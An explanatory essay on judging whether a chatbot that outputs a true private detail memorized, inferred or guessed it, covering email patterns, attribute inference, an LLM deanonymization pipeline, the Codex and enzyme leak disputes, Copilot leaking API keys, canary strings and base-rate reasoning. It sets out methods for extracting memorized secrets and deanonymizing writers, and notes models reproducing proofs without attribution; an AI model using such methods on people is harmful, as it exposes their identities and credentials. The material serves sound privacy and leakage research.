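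Suppose a chatbot gives the correct work email address of Maria Lopez, who has never put it online. Three of her colleagues' addresses are on the web, all in the format firstname.surname. From these, the model gives an 80% probability that the firm uses this format. If it does, the format produces the right address for 95% of employees, and the rest have namesakes, double surnames or names they no longer use. The model therefore has a 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% chance of getting Lopez's address right without having seen it.

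If the model had memorized the address, it might produce it 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio for memorization is then 0.9 / 0.76, or about 1.2. The correct address is therefore almost no evidence of memorization, even though typing letters at random would almost never produce it.

Suppose the firm employs a second Maria Lopez, whose address has a 7 after the surname. A model that was only filling in the pattern might add that 7 one time in a hundred, so the ratio is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. If an investigator began with odds of 10 to 1 against memorization, the ordinary address would change them only to about 8 to 1 against, while the irregular one would change them to 9 to 1 in favour.

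An investigator should therefore ask the chatbot about employees whose addresses break the pattern, and about invented employees. If it supplies addresses for the invented ones just as readily, it is filling in a pattern. Web addresses, file names and phone extensions follow patterns too, so a chatbot can name a real page on a company's internal network without having seen it.

### Clues about a person

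*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models could infer personal attributes from ordinary posts. The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles, and human readers labelled attributes such as location, age, occupation and income. The researchers then gave the posts to several models and asked for the same attributes. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got the right answer on its first guess about 85% of the time and within its first three guesses about 95% of the time.

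In one example, the writer complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 named Melbourne, which is strongly associated with this way of turning across traffic. The writer had not mentioned the city and might easily have believed that the post did not reveal it.

The 85% applies to attributes that a human reader could also work out from the profile, so it doesn't measure how a model would do with posts that contain no useful clues. Today's models are also much stronger than GPT-4 was. When a chatbot correctly identifies where a user lives, the investigator should search the conversation for words like "hook turn" as well as for the city's name.

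Mireshghallah and Li distinguish this kind of inference from finding scattered information online. In their example, ChatGPT's deep research mode, which runs long web searches, found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment in a web page's code, which browsers don't normally display. The owner could have read the whole page and honestly reported that the name wasn't there, but the model didn't have to infer the name because it was in a public source.

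### Naming the writer of an anonymous text

A chatbot may also identify who wrote a text that is new to it. The writer's earlier work may be in the training data or on the web, and it can share subjects, opinions, places and habits of style with the new text.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such links between two collections of pseudonymous profiles:

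1. A language model extracts details from each profile that could help to identify its owner.
2. The software converts these details into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and uses them to find the most similar profiles in the other collection.
3. A language model compares the best candidates and decides whether any of them belongs to the same person.

To check the results, the researchers used pairs of profiles that they knew belonged to the same person. In one test, they split one user's Reddit history into two parts and treated the parts as two people. In their best result, the method found 68% of the true pairs, and 90% of the links it made were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none of the pairs at that level of accuracy.

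Suppose an essayist pastes an unpublished draft into a chatbot and it names her as the author. Before concluding that the draft leaked, she should check whether the product had her name from her account. Then she could try unpublished drafts by 19 other people on similar subjects. If the chatbot attributes eight of those to her as well, it may name a well-known essayist whenever it reads an essay of that sort. Its correct answer is then evidence that it recognised her, but with a likelihood ratio of at most 19 / 8, or about 2.4.

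### A fact spread over many documents

In these examples, the clues were in front of the model when it answered. A model can also combine clues during training. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots*. They further trained OpenAI models on short documents, each giving the distance between a known city and a place called "City 50337". No document gave the place's real name.

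Each distance puts the unknown city on a circle around a known one, and three circles are normally enough to fix a single point. A person with a map could work out that City 50337 was Paris. After the extra training, the models could often identify it too, and could answer questions about what country it was in or what people eat there. The researchers didn't show them the distances again or let them reason in writing before they answered.

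In other tests, the researchers trained models on the results of individual coin tosses, and the models could then identify whether the coin was biased. Models trained only on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could sometimes produce its formula. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated facts.

In this experiment, every document was about the same hidden fact. Clues about a real secret are usually fewer and mixed with much irrelevant text. But the retrained Wikipedia model described earlier still got many facts right without the sentences that stated them, so models may also be able to infer unstated facts from ordinary text. A model might work out a company's launch date from a job advertisement, a supplier's accounts and a building permit. If it gives that date, a search for the date in its training data may find nothing, and the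 company may wrongly suspect an employee of leaking it.

### The Erdős problems of October 2025

A sufficiently capable model can work out a true, specific and unpublished mathematical result from public knowledge. Before crediting a model with this, someone has to establish that the result is unpublished.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of them marked as open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted his post.

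Finding the papers was useful because Bloom had missed them, but GPT-5 had not derived the solutions. The mistake was to treat one expert's failure to find a source as proof that none existed.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind later counted how often this happened in a larger search. They used Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open and settled the status of 13. The literature already contained solutions to eight of these (62%), and the solutions to the other five appeared to be new.

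The researchers also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without indicating that the proof came from there. A mathematician who checks such a proof will find that it is correct, but cannot tell from its correctness where it came from.

The 62% should not serve as a base rate for all of mathematics. Many Erdős problems were still marked open because few people had looked at them, but people would almost certainly have noticed an old solution to a famous problem. Models have also improved a lot since then. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved a well-known problem that Erdős posed in 1946, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge used one of Anthropic's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

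### The Codex dispute

A few months later, Alpöge was involved in a dispute over whether an AI result had come from unpublished work. Tom Howarth reported on this dispute and one other case in *Science* in October 2026, and Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) summarises his report.

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year on a personal project with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They were studying whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer to the best-known form of the question, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations. The Euler equations are a simpler version without viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that a smooth outside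 force can make the Euler equations break down.

They used several AI models, including OpenAI's through Codex, its coding tool. Buckmaster says that they put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Then OpenAI announced that its own system had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. The dates, as Buckmaster and OpenAI give them, are close together:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
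|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler result |
| August 22 | They check it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears rumours that two of the Clay Institute's prize problems have fallen, and sets its model to work on all the open ones |
| September 5 | OpenAI's system finds its Navier–Stokes proof |
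| September 6 | OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean and talks to Buckmaster |
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes |

Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had seen or trained on the pair's Codex sessions. He says OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. He was suspicious because OpenAI's proof also used an outside force. He thought almost nobody else was taking that approach, and doubted that a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. But he said he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data, and that he was not accusing anyone.

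OpenAI gave its side in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company ran a large system of AI agents, which are copies of a model that work on a task and exchange messages. It gave separate groups different versions of the problem, including two that allow an outside force. Nearly 100 agents first solved the Euler problem with no outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

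This account makes the shared use of a force less suspicious. A force gives a solver more freedom to construct a breakdown, and the official problem statement already permits one. The approach also had a public source. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American says the two mathematicians originated the approach that OpenAI's system used, and Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found this work without seeing any of the pair's drafts.

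Suppose a system that had learned from the drafts had a 95% chance of using a force, and a system that had read only the public papers had a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio in favour of leakage is then 1.9. If we ignored the public papers as a common source and put the second probability at 2%, the ratio would be almost 48, and the shared approach would wrongly look like strong evidence of leakage.

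### What OpenAI's statements rule out

OpenAI's denials became stronger over a few days, but they did not all cover the same thing.

| Statement | What it rules out, if true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| September 6, as Buckmaster recalls it: the model did not look up user data | Agents opening the pair's sessions while they worked | Training on the sessions |
| September 8: OpenAI's researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its publication | Staff or agents reading the drafts | An improvement to the model from "de-identified data", meaning usage data without the users' identities |
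| September 9: Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not have influenced the system | Any effect of those prompts, including through training | His older prompts, and Alpöge's |

OpenAI called the improvement from de-identified data unlikely, but said on September 8 that it could not rule it out. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told reporters that neither people nor AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, according to The Next Web. Like the first statement in the table, his statement is about what the system could look up while it worked, not what the model had trained on.

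On September 9, OpenAI told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's recent Codex prompts to have influenced the system, including through training. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, asked why the denial covered only two months and how OpenAI could now rule out something it had been unable to rule out before.

The two statements can both be true. OpenAI's September 8 statement covered any data from the pair's use of its products at any time, and its statement the next day covered one person's prompts to one product over a limited period. A company could be sure about recent prompts if, for example, user data always took more than two months to reach its training runs. OpenAI would have to document such a delay for outsiders to give it much weight.

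The two months include August 15, when the pair obtained their Euler result, so the denial covers the most valuable part of their work, but only what went through Buckmaster's account. According to Research POP's summary of the *Science* report, OpenAI later said its investigation had confirmed that the recent Codex activity of both men could not have influenced the model or the result. The September 9 statement named only Buckmaster, so the later one covers more, but it is still limited to recent activity.

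Older drafts could have contained the general approach and some preliminary results, but not the August proof. Training on them might have made the model slightly better at this kind of problem without giving it anything to copy. OpenAI could detect this effect only by comparing its model with one trained without the drafts, which would cost far more than searching a log.

OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, and anyone who knows the necessary mathematics can check this by comparing the published proofs line by line. OpenAI also says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. But outsiders can't inspect the training data or Codex logs, and they would need to know whether the pair's accounts allowed training on their conversations.

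According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck says he was surprised to learn on a call with Buckmaster that the pair had solved Euler and not Navier–Stokes. He would have known this if he had read the drafts, so his statement fits OpenAI's account. But it is weak evidence, because only Bubeck can know what he expected.

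It seems unlikely that OpenAI's staff or agents read the drafts, though training on older sessions could have had a small effect. Rumours about the work did affect the project. OpenAI says they prompted it to start, and it later realised that they concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. Even a false or garbled rumour that somebody has solved a problem can lead a company to devote a great deal of computing to it.

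### The enzyme dispute

The other case in the *Science* report concerns biology. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system while exploring DNA data with only high-level direction from its scientists. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the system to CRISPR, a set of repeated sequences in bacterial DNA that became the basis of a gene-editing method. The new system's enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA, and repeats like those in CRISPR lie near their genes. Anthropic does not yet know what the system does.

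Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a doctoral student in computational biology at the University of Copenhagen, objected a few days later. He and his colleagues had been studying related enzymes since 2022 and had shared unpublished drafts with Claude. Anthropic's system overlapped with their work, particularly in the repeats near the reverse transcriptases and the molecules associated with them. Still, *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (张, 2026) reports that he had no proof that Anthropic had used his material. In *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, published in 2026, The Irish Times also covered his doubts.

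Anthropic replied that it had not known of any earlier research on the same biology. It said Claude's particular contribution was recognising that the enzymes belonged to a larger system, and that it had not trained Claude on transcripts of users' conversations. That last statement needs more detail, because Anthropic has used consumer chats for training since September 2025 unless the user opts out. An outsider would want to know which model made the discovery, when its training data ended, and what kind of account the Copenhagen group used.

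The overlap is weak evidence of a leak, because the repeats are in the bacteria's DNA and any competent search of the same sequences could find them. It would be much more suspicious if Claude had used the group's private name for the enzymes, or had divided them into the same families when the data supported several other divisions.

### Telling derivation from leakage

Dates can rule out a leak. If a system produced its result before the researchers first typed theirs into a chatbot, the result can't have come from their chats. If the system's result came later, as in the Codex dispute, a leak is possible, but the timing is weak evidence for one because two groups working on a popular problem often finish close together. Researchers can make this check easier by keeping a dated record of each idea, which tools they entered it into, and when.

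The intermediate steps often reveal more about an idea's origin than the result does. A system that derives a proof usually leaves failed attempts, partial results and corrections that lead to the final idea. If a complete and unusual argument appears suddenly, the investigator should look for a source, although the model may have reasoned in steps the log doesn't include. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes. An outside mathematician who could search them for the first appearance of each main idea would learn more about its origin than from the finished proof.

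Shared arbitrary choices are especially useful evidence of copying in mathematics, because correct proofs of the same theorem must agree on so much else. Suppose a draft uses the constant 1/37 at a step where hundreds of other values would work. If a system that had learned from the draft would use 1/37 about 30% of the time, and an independent solver 0.5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 60 in favor of the system having learned from the draft. But if an older public paper also used 1/37, an independent solver might copy it from there just as often, and the ratio would fall to about 1. The same applies to unusual notation and to errors, such as the swapped digits in the melting point.

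Some scientists now remove such details before using a chatbot. 张 reports that Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive biology at the University of Münster, replaces the names of variables in her code with generic labels before asking an AI model to look for errors. This reveals less about her experiments but leaves fewer distinctive names she could later use to prove a leak.

An investigator should also find out whether the system, given the same computing resources, can solve problems of similar difficulty and subject that nobody has discussed with it. If it solves 12 out of 20, its chance of deriving the disputed result by itself is perhaps 60%. Even if a leaked draft would have guaranteed success, the result is then only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, times as likely with a leak as without one. If it solves none of the 20, its success rate is probably below 14%, and the ratio is at least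 about 7.

OpenAI's system did well on a rough version of this test. It solved the Euler problem for a fluid with no outside force acting on it, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not done. OpenAI also told the Australian broadcaster ABC that it had since made substantial progress on another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. The Euler result makes it plausible that the system could have solved Navier–Stokes without the drafts. It doesn't prove that the system did, because the same model produced both proofs and any training on the drafts could have helped with both.

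As models improve, it becomes more likely that a model worked out any given result from public information. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Resolution, told reporters that models could keep reaching scientists' results first even if they never saw private data, because there is already so much published knowledge to build on. Sara Hooker, a co-founder of the AI company Adaption, argues that AI agents are still poor at choosing the questions that lead to discoveries. If she is right, an investigator should pay particular attention to how the model came to ask an unusual question. In the Codex dispute, OpenAI chose a famous problem after hearing a rumour. In the enzyme dispute, the useful evidence would be the record of how Claude came to examine those particular enzymes.

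## Coincidence and base rates

A model can also produce a true detail by luck, without having seen or inferred it. In many reports, any working phone number would have caused the same alarm, so the chance of an alarming coincidence is higher than the chance of hitting one particular number. People often dismiss luck by quoting the smaller chance, such as one in ten billion for Daniel Abraham's phone number.

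### What has to match

At the end of 2024, US phone carriers held 1,787 million numbers and had assigned 1,038 million of them, or 58.1%, to customers. These figures come from the tables in the FCC's *Numbering Resource Utilization in the United States* (2026). The FCC is the US telecommunications regulator. (Its opening summary has 53.1%, which does not agree with the tables.) From these figures we can work out how often a made-up number would match something:

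| How the model makes up a US number | Chance that it belongs to somebody | Chance that it belongs to one particular person |
|---|---|---|
| It follows only the basic format | At least 16% | 1 in 6.4 billion |
| It picks from all numbers that carriers hold | 58% | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| It picks from the numbers that carriers hold in Montana | 46% | 1 in 6.3 million |
| It has the first six digits of a mobile number right and guesses the last four | About 80% | 1 in 10,000 |

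The basic format requires only that neither the area code nor the three digits after it start with 0 or 1, which allows 800 × 800 × 10,000 = 6.4 billion numbers. The 16% is a minimum because Canada and many Caribbean countries use the same format, and some of the other numbers belong to people there. The chances also vary by area code within the country. Carriers had assigned 75.6% of their numbers in 929 (New York) but only 32.5% in 906 (Michigan).

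A made-up Montana number is therefore about three million times as likely to belong to somebody as to belong to a particular person. Some of these customers are businesses with many numbers, so not every match would reach a private person. Still, if a chatbot invents a help line for a company, there is a good chance that a stranger will start getting the calls. The stranger will be startled, but about half the other numbers the chatbot might have invented also belong to someone. If the user asks for a named person's number and gets it, the right-hand column applies instead, and coincidence is far less likely.

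The owner may also find the number on an old web page, as Daniel Abraham did. Such a page must exist if the model copied the number from it, but it could also exist if the model made the number up. Suppose one owner in four could find their number online. Then such a page is only four times as likely to exist when the model copied the number as when it made the number up.

### Keys that look real

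Software often logs in to online services with a key, a long string that works like a password. Programmers sometimes leave these keys in code they publish. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Do Not Give Away My Secrets*, tested whether AI coding tools would reveal them. They took 900 GitHub files containing 18 types of key, deleted the keys, and asked GitHub Copilot and five other models and tools to fill in the gaps.

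Copilot made 8,127 suggestions. The researchers counted 2,702 of them as plausible keys because they had the right format for their type, looked random enough, and contained no English words or simple patterns such as "ABCD". A made-up key can pass all these checks, so the researchers also searched GitHub for each one.

In the final version of the paper, from 2024, the search found 200 of Copilot's keys, or about 7%. Of these, 103 were the keys that the researchers had deleted from the files, and 97 were other keys. The first version's abstract gave "at least 3.6%", which is the share of the 97 alone.

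| Tool or model | Plausible keys | Found on GitHub | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,702 | 200 | 7% |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer | 129 | 18 | 14% |
| Code Llama | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Stable Code | 52 | 11 | 21% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 444 | 8 | 2% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 94 | 4 | 4% |

Gemini had the highest success rate at producing plausible keys, 81%, but the search found the smallest share of its keys. In their prompts, the researchers told the two chatbots how each key should begin and how long it should be, which made a convincing fake easier to write. One researcher also wrote some short prompts by hand instead of using real files, which is closer to what an ordinary user might do. Gemini produced 179 plausible keys in response to these, and the search found none of them.

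The 200 matches can't be luck. Suppose a key contains 16 random characters drawn from 36 letters and digits, and GitHub contains a million such keys. The chance that any of 2,702 made-up keys would match one of them is about one in 3 quadrillion. The researchers therefore concluded that the tools had memorized the keys they found.

Some of the other 2,502 keys may also be real. GitHub's search covers only the current main version of each project, so it misses keys that a programmer has since deleted or kept in a side version. A key may also have come from another website. The researchers therefore treat their 7% as a lower bound. If the search finds half of all memorized keys, Copilot had memorized 400 in total, and 200 of the missing 2,502 (8%) are real. If it finds only a fifth, 800 of them (32%) are real. We can't tell from the experiment which estimate is closer.

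The researchers also tried to log in with some of the keys. For ethical reasons they tested only three types, which programmers use to try out payment systems without moving real money. Two keys worked, and both were examples that the payment company Stripe had printed in its instructions for programmers. Five of the six tools produced one of them and four produced the other. These two were probably among the least secret keys in the study, even though a working key sounds like the most serious kind of leak.

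### Measuring specificity in bits

To compare a key with a phone number or a first name, we can measure how specific each one is in bits:

bits = log₂(1 / p)

Here p is the chance that a guess would match if the model had no access to the fact. A coin toss has one bit, and each further bit halves the chance of a lucky match. The last column of the table shows how many lucky matches to expect from a billion chatbot guesses at that kind of detail.

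| Detail | Chance of a lucky match | Bits | Lucky matches in a billion guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first name that one person in 50 has | 1 in 50 | 5.6 | 20 million |
| A birthday, without the year | 1 in 365 | 8.5 | 2.7 million |
| A random four-digit code | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 100,000 |
| A particular person's number in Montana | 1 in 6.3 million | 22.6 | 158 |
| The BIG-bench canary | About 1 in 10³⁶ | About 120 | None |

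Only the part of the detail that the prompt did not reveal counts. If the user has already typed the first two digits of a four-digit code, a correct answer provides 6.6 bits of information rather than 13.3.

The estimated chance of a lucky guess must also account for how the model guesses. *Lecture 5*, from a university statistics course, compares the chances of being assigned the phone number 358-6049 or 111-1111 if the phone company picks digits at random. The two are equally likely, although 111-1111 feels like a much bigger coincidence because we notice the pattern. But a language model doesn't pick digits at random, and may produce some sequences far more often than others. The people whose secrets it seems to guess don't choose them at random either. If 5% of people choose 1234 as their code and the model always guesses 1234, a correct guess has only 4.3 bits of surprisal.

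Adding up the bits of several details can overstate the evidence when the details are related. Suppose a chatbot correctly states that a user's sister is called Noelle and was born on December 25. A birthday normally provides 8.5 bits, but parents may choose the name because of the date. If one Noelle in ten was born on Christmas Day, the birthday adds only 3.3 bits to those from the name.

The blog post *Does a trillion to one make sense* (2009) makes a similar objection to the tiny probabilities that experts quote for DNA matches. Its author argues that nobody can justify a probability below one in a trillion without something like a trillion trials, because such a figure usually depends on an untested assumption that the markers are independent. The post makes an exception for cases where we know how chance works, such as 100 tosses of a fair coin. A randomly generated computer identifier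 is also such a case.

The BIG-bench canary, for example, is a random string that the benchmark's makers put into their test files. It has 32 hexadecimal digits, a few of them fixed by a standard format. If a billion people each made a billion guesses, the chance that any of them would hit it is about one in a billion billion. Yet *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have all reproduced it. Luck can't explain this, so if no search or prompt supplied the string, the models must have memorized it.

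Ruling out luck shows that the string was in the training data, but not which document it came from. It therefore doesn't establish the post's further conclusion that the developers trained on benchmarks, the test collections that the canary was supposed to keep out. As the post mentions, other benchmarks copied the original canary into their own, and bloggers included it in articles about testing AI. A model could have learned the string from those articles without seeing the test questions. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter out pages with canaries, and someone with direct knowledge of Gemini replied to the post that Google instead removes text containing the questions themselves.

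### A billion conversations

In 1986, Evelyn Marie Adams won the New Jersey lottery for the second time in four months. The press reported odds of one in 17 trillion, which was correct for one given person who buys a single ticket for each of two lotteries, but nobody had picked out Adams beforehand. Two Purdue University statisticians, Stephen Samuels and George McCabe, calculated that the chance of somebody in the United States winning twice was better than one in 30 over four months and better than even over seven years (Kolata, 1990, *The Law of Truly Large Numbers*).

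Kolata was writing about a 1989 paper on coincidences by the Harvard statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller, who had spent ten years collecting examples. Mosteller filled 13 thick notebooks and Diaconis 200 folders. They sorted the stories by explanation:

- Some had a hidden cause and so were not really coincidences.
- Some seemed remarkable because of selective memory, or because people are sensitive to certain kinds of event.
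- Many were chance events that are much more likely than people imagine.

The lottery story belongs in the last group. Diaconis and Mosteller explained such cases by a principle they called the law of truly large numbers: with a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen. If something happens to one person in a million each day, it happens about 250 times a day in a country of 250 million people.

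Shared birthdays follow the same logic. In a class of 85 students, the chance that one of the others has your birthday is about 21%, but the chance that some two students share a birthday is over 99.99%, because there are 84 pairs that include you and 3,570 pairs in the whole class. A user who receives a startling answer naturally thinks about the chance of it happening to them, but someone who reads about it online should consider the chance of it happening to any user, since any user's startling answer could have become the story.

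Suppose, using rough numbers, that people have a billion conversations with chatbots each week, which is a cautious figure for products with hundreds of millions of users. Suppose also that in one conversation in a thousand, the chatbot makes up a detail about a real person or company that the user can check, and that one in a thousand of these details happens to match something unpublished. The chance of a match is then one in a million per conversation, so we should expect 1,000 matches a week, or 52,000 a year, without any leak. If one in a thousand of the users who get a match posts about it, the public will see about one such case a week.

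The other 999,999,000 conversations each week go unreported. Someone who asks for a rival firm's launch date and gets the wrong one has no story to tell, and someone who dials an invented number that isn't in use hangs up. Diaconis told Kolata that people tell others when a one-in-a-million event happens to them. According to Singal (2004), Diaconis and Mosteller also found in *Coincidences* that people remember notable events and forget humdrum ones, so coincidences seem more frequent than they are.

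Because of this selection, the mere fact that someone has reported a startling match is almost no evidence of memorization. We would expect such reports whether or not models ever reproduce private text, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Real leaks can also go unreported. For example, a user who gets a stranger's real access code from a chatbot will probably assume it is made up. We therefore can't use the number of reports to estimate how often models reveal memorized details.

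### Near misses and many possible targets

A match is also more likely if several different answers would have impressed the user. Suppose Dana lives in Montana and has 200 local numbers saved in her phone. She asks a chatbot for a plumber's number, and it makes up a Montana number. The table shows the chance that the answer will startle her.

| What Dana would count as a match | Chance | Bits |
|---|---|---|
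| Her brother's number | 1 in 6.3 million | 22.6 |
| The number of any of her 200 contacts | 1 in 32,000 | 15.0 |
| Any contact's number, with up to one wrong digit | About 1 in 500 | 9.0 |
| The same, in any of five answers | About 1 in 100 | 6.6 |

Allowing one wrong digit multiplies the chance of a match by about 64, because each of the seven digits after the area code could have nine other values. By the last row, a match that seemed to have 22.6 bits has fewer bits than a correctly guessed birthday.

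Dana would not feel that she had lowered her standards, because she never decided to accept near misses or to include all her contacts. She noticed that one answer looked familiar. If it was her brother's number, she will remember it as a match with her brother, although her dentist's number would have surprised her too. An investigator has to ask what other answers would have led to the same report.

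The likelihood of a chance match is even harder to judge with words than with digits. If a chatbot tells an employee that her firm is planning "a restructuring in the spring", she could count a merger, a round of redundancies or a new department as a restructuring, and March, April or May as spring. The claim might come true at a third of large firms in any year, in which case a match carries 1.6 bits of information.

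### Two startling phone numbers

Suppose first that the made-up plumber's number exactly matches that of Dana's brother. She has checked that the chatbot had no access to her contacts and did not search the web. His number is on an old club page, so the model could have memorized it.

Before the match, we need the chance that the model would answer a question about a plumber with a memorized number belonging to one of her contacts. The question has nothing to do with any of them, so suppose that this happens once in a million such answers. In the remaining cases, the model makes up a number. If it used a contact's memorized number, a match was certain. If it made one up, the chance of matching any of her contacts was 1 in 32,000. By Bayes' rule:

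odds of memorization = (1 / 1,000,000) × 32,000 = about 1 to 31

The probability that the model had memorized the number is therefore about 3%, even though the chance of producing her brother's number by luck was one in 6.3 million. Memorization explains the match well, but it very rarely leads to a wrong answer of this kind.

Now suppose that Dana asks for her brother's number by name, and the chatbot gives it correctly. If the model made up a Montana number, the chance of a match is 1 in 6.3 million, because no other contact's number will do. Memorization is now a much better candidate, because the prompt contains the name that appeared beside the number. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues described earlier, small models produced the right phone number from the owner's name in fewer than one attempt in ten thousand. Suppose that the chatbot would do so once in ten thousand attempts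 for a number in its training data, and that there is a 10% chance that her brother's number was in that data. The chance of a correct answer from memory is then one in 100,000:

odds of memorization = (1 / 100,000) × 6,300,000 = 63 to 1

The probability of memorization is now about 98%. The two cases are easier to compare if we imagine ten million users in each situation:

| | Asked for a plumber, got a contact's number | Asked for the brother by name, got his number |
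|---|---|---|
| Matches by luck | About 315 | About 1.6 |
| Matches from memorization | 10 | 100 |
| Share of matches that came from memorization | 3% | 98% |

If only the startled users post about their experience, the posts in the plumber column will still include about 31 lucky matches for every memorized one. In the other column, this selection doesn't make coincidence a plausible explanation, because even ten million users would produce only one or two lucky matches.

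Both results depend on the assumed rates. If the model gives a contact's memorized number in one of every 10,000 plumber answers, the first probability rises from 3% to 76%. If it remembers the brother's number a hundred times less often than assumed, the second falls from 98% to 39%. The investigator should therefore try a range of plausible rates and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### Questions fixed in advance

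Diaconis told Kolata about a similar problem in medicine. Researchers looking through the results of a drug trial may find a group of patients in which twice as many people died on drug A as on drug B. If they have looked at enough groups, they would expect to find one like that by chance, but drug A might really be dangerous. Diaconis and Mosteller didn't want people to dismiss such patterns, because an apparent coincidence sometimes has a hidden cause.

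The best way to find out is to treat the first match as a reason for a test and then collect new evidence. For a company that suspects a chatbot of knowing its internal plans, the test could go as follows:

1. Write ten new questions whose answers appear only in internal documents. Leave out the question that caused the suspicion, and anything that an outsider could work out from public hints.
2. Write down exactly which answers will count as correct, including spellings and how far a date or figure may be off.
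3. Estimate how often a model would guess correctly, by asking the same kinds of question about similar firms.
4. Decide how many times to ask each question and which answer will count. Stop at that number, whether or not the results look promising.
5. Send the list to someone outside the project before asking anything, so that nobody can change it later.
6. Have the answers marked by a person who doesn't know which firm is under investigation, and report all ten results.

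Suppose an investigator asks a model ten independent questions. A model with no inside knowledge would get each one right 10% of the time, while a model that had learned from the documents would do so 60% of the time. The first model would get at least three right about 7% of the time, so three correct answers would not be very convincing. It would get at least five right only 0.16% of the time, compared with 83% for the second. A score of five or more is therefore about 510 times as likely from the second model as from the first. An investigator who began with odds of 100 to 1 against inside knowledge would end with odds of about 5 to 1 in favour.

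For a single phone number, there may be no other questions to ask. Dana could decide that only the exact digits will count, then follow up the plumber's answer by asking for her brother's number, giving his name. If the chatbot gives the exact digits, luck becomes a very poor explanation. If it doesn't, she has learned little, as with any failed test for memorization.

### The song lyrics case

In November 2025, a German court had to decide whether coincidence could explain a chatbot's output. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* names two of the songs, "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" by Rolf Zuckowski. GEMA argued that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics and that ChatGPT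 then reproduced them, sometimes word for word.

The Regional Court of Munich I largely ruled for GEMA on November 11. It held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*. The prompts were simple questions, such as what the refrain of a named song is, and no deceptive prompting was needed, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The simplicity of the prompts matters for coincidence as well as liability, because a prompt that contained half the lyrics would have left the model much less to supply.

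Counting bits is one way to check the court's reason. If a model that had never seen a song could guess each next word correctly one time in ten, each word would contain about 3.3 bits and a 100-word lyric about 332, far more than the canary. The true figure might be much lower, because refrains repeat and rhymes make some words easier to guess. But even if the model had a 50% chance of guessing each word, the lyric would contain 100 bits, and a billion guesses would have less than one chance in a billion trillion of producing the whole text.

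A long text can also be strong evidence against coincidence despite a few mistakes. If we accept any version with up to five wrong words out of 100, about 74 of those 100 bits remain, still far too many to explain by luck. By contrast, allowing one wrong digit in Dana's brother's number reduces 22.6 bits to about 16.6. The court's argument is therefore sound for whole lyrics, but it would be much weaker for a single line made of common phrases, such as "I can't live without you".

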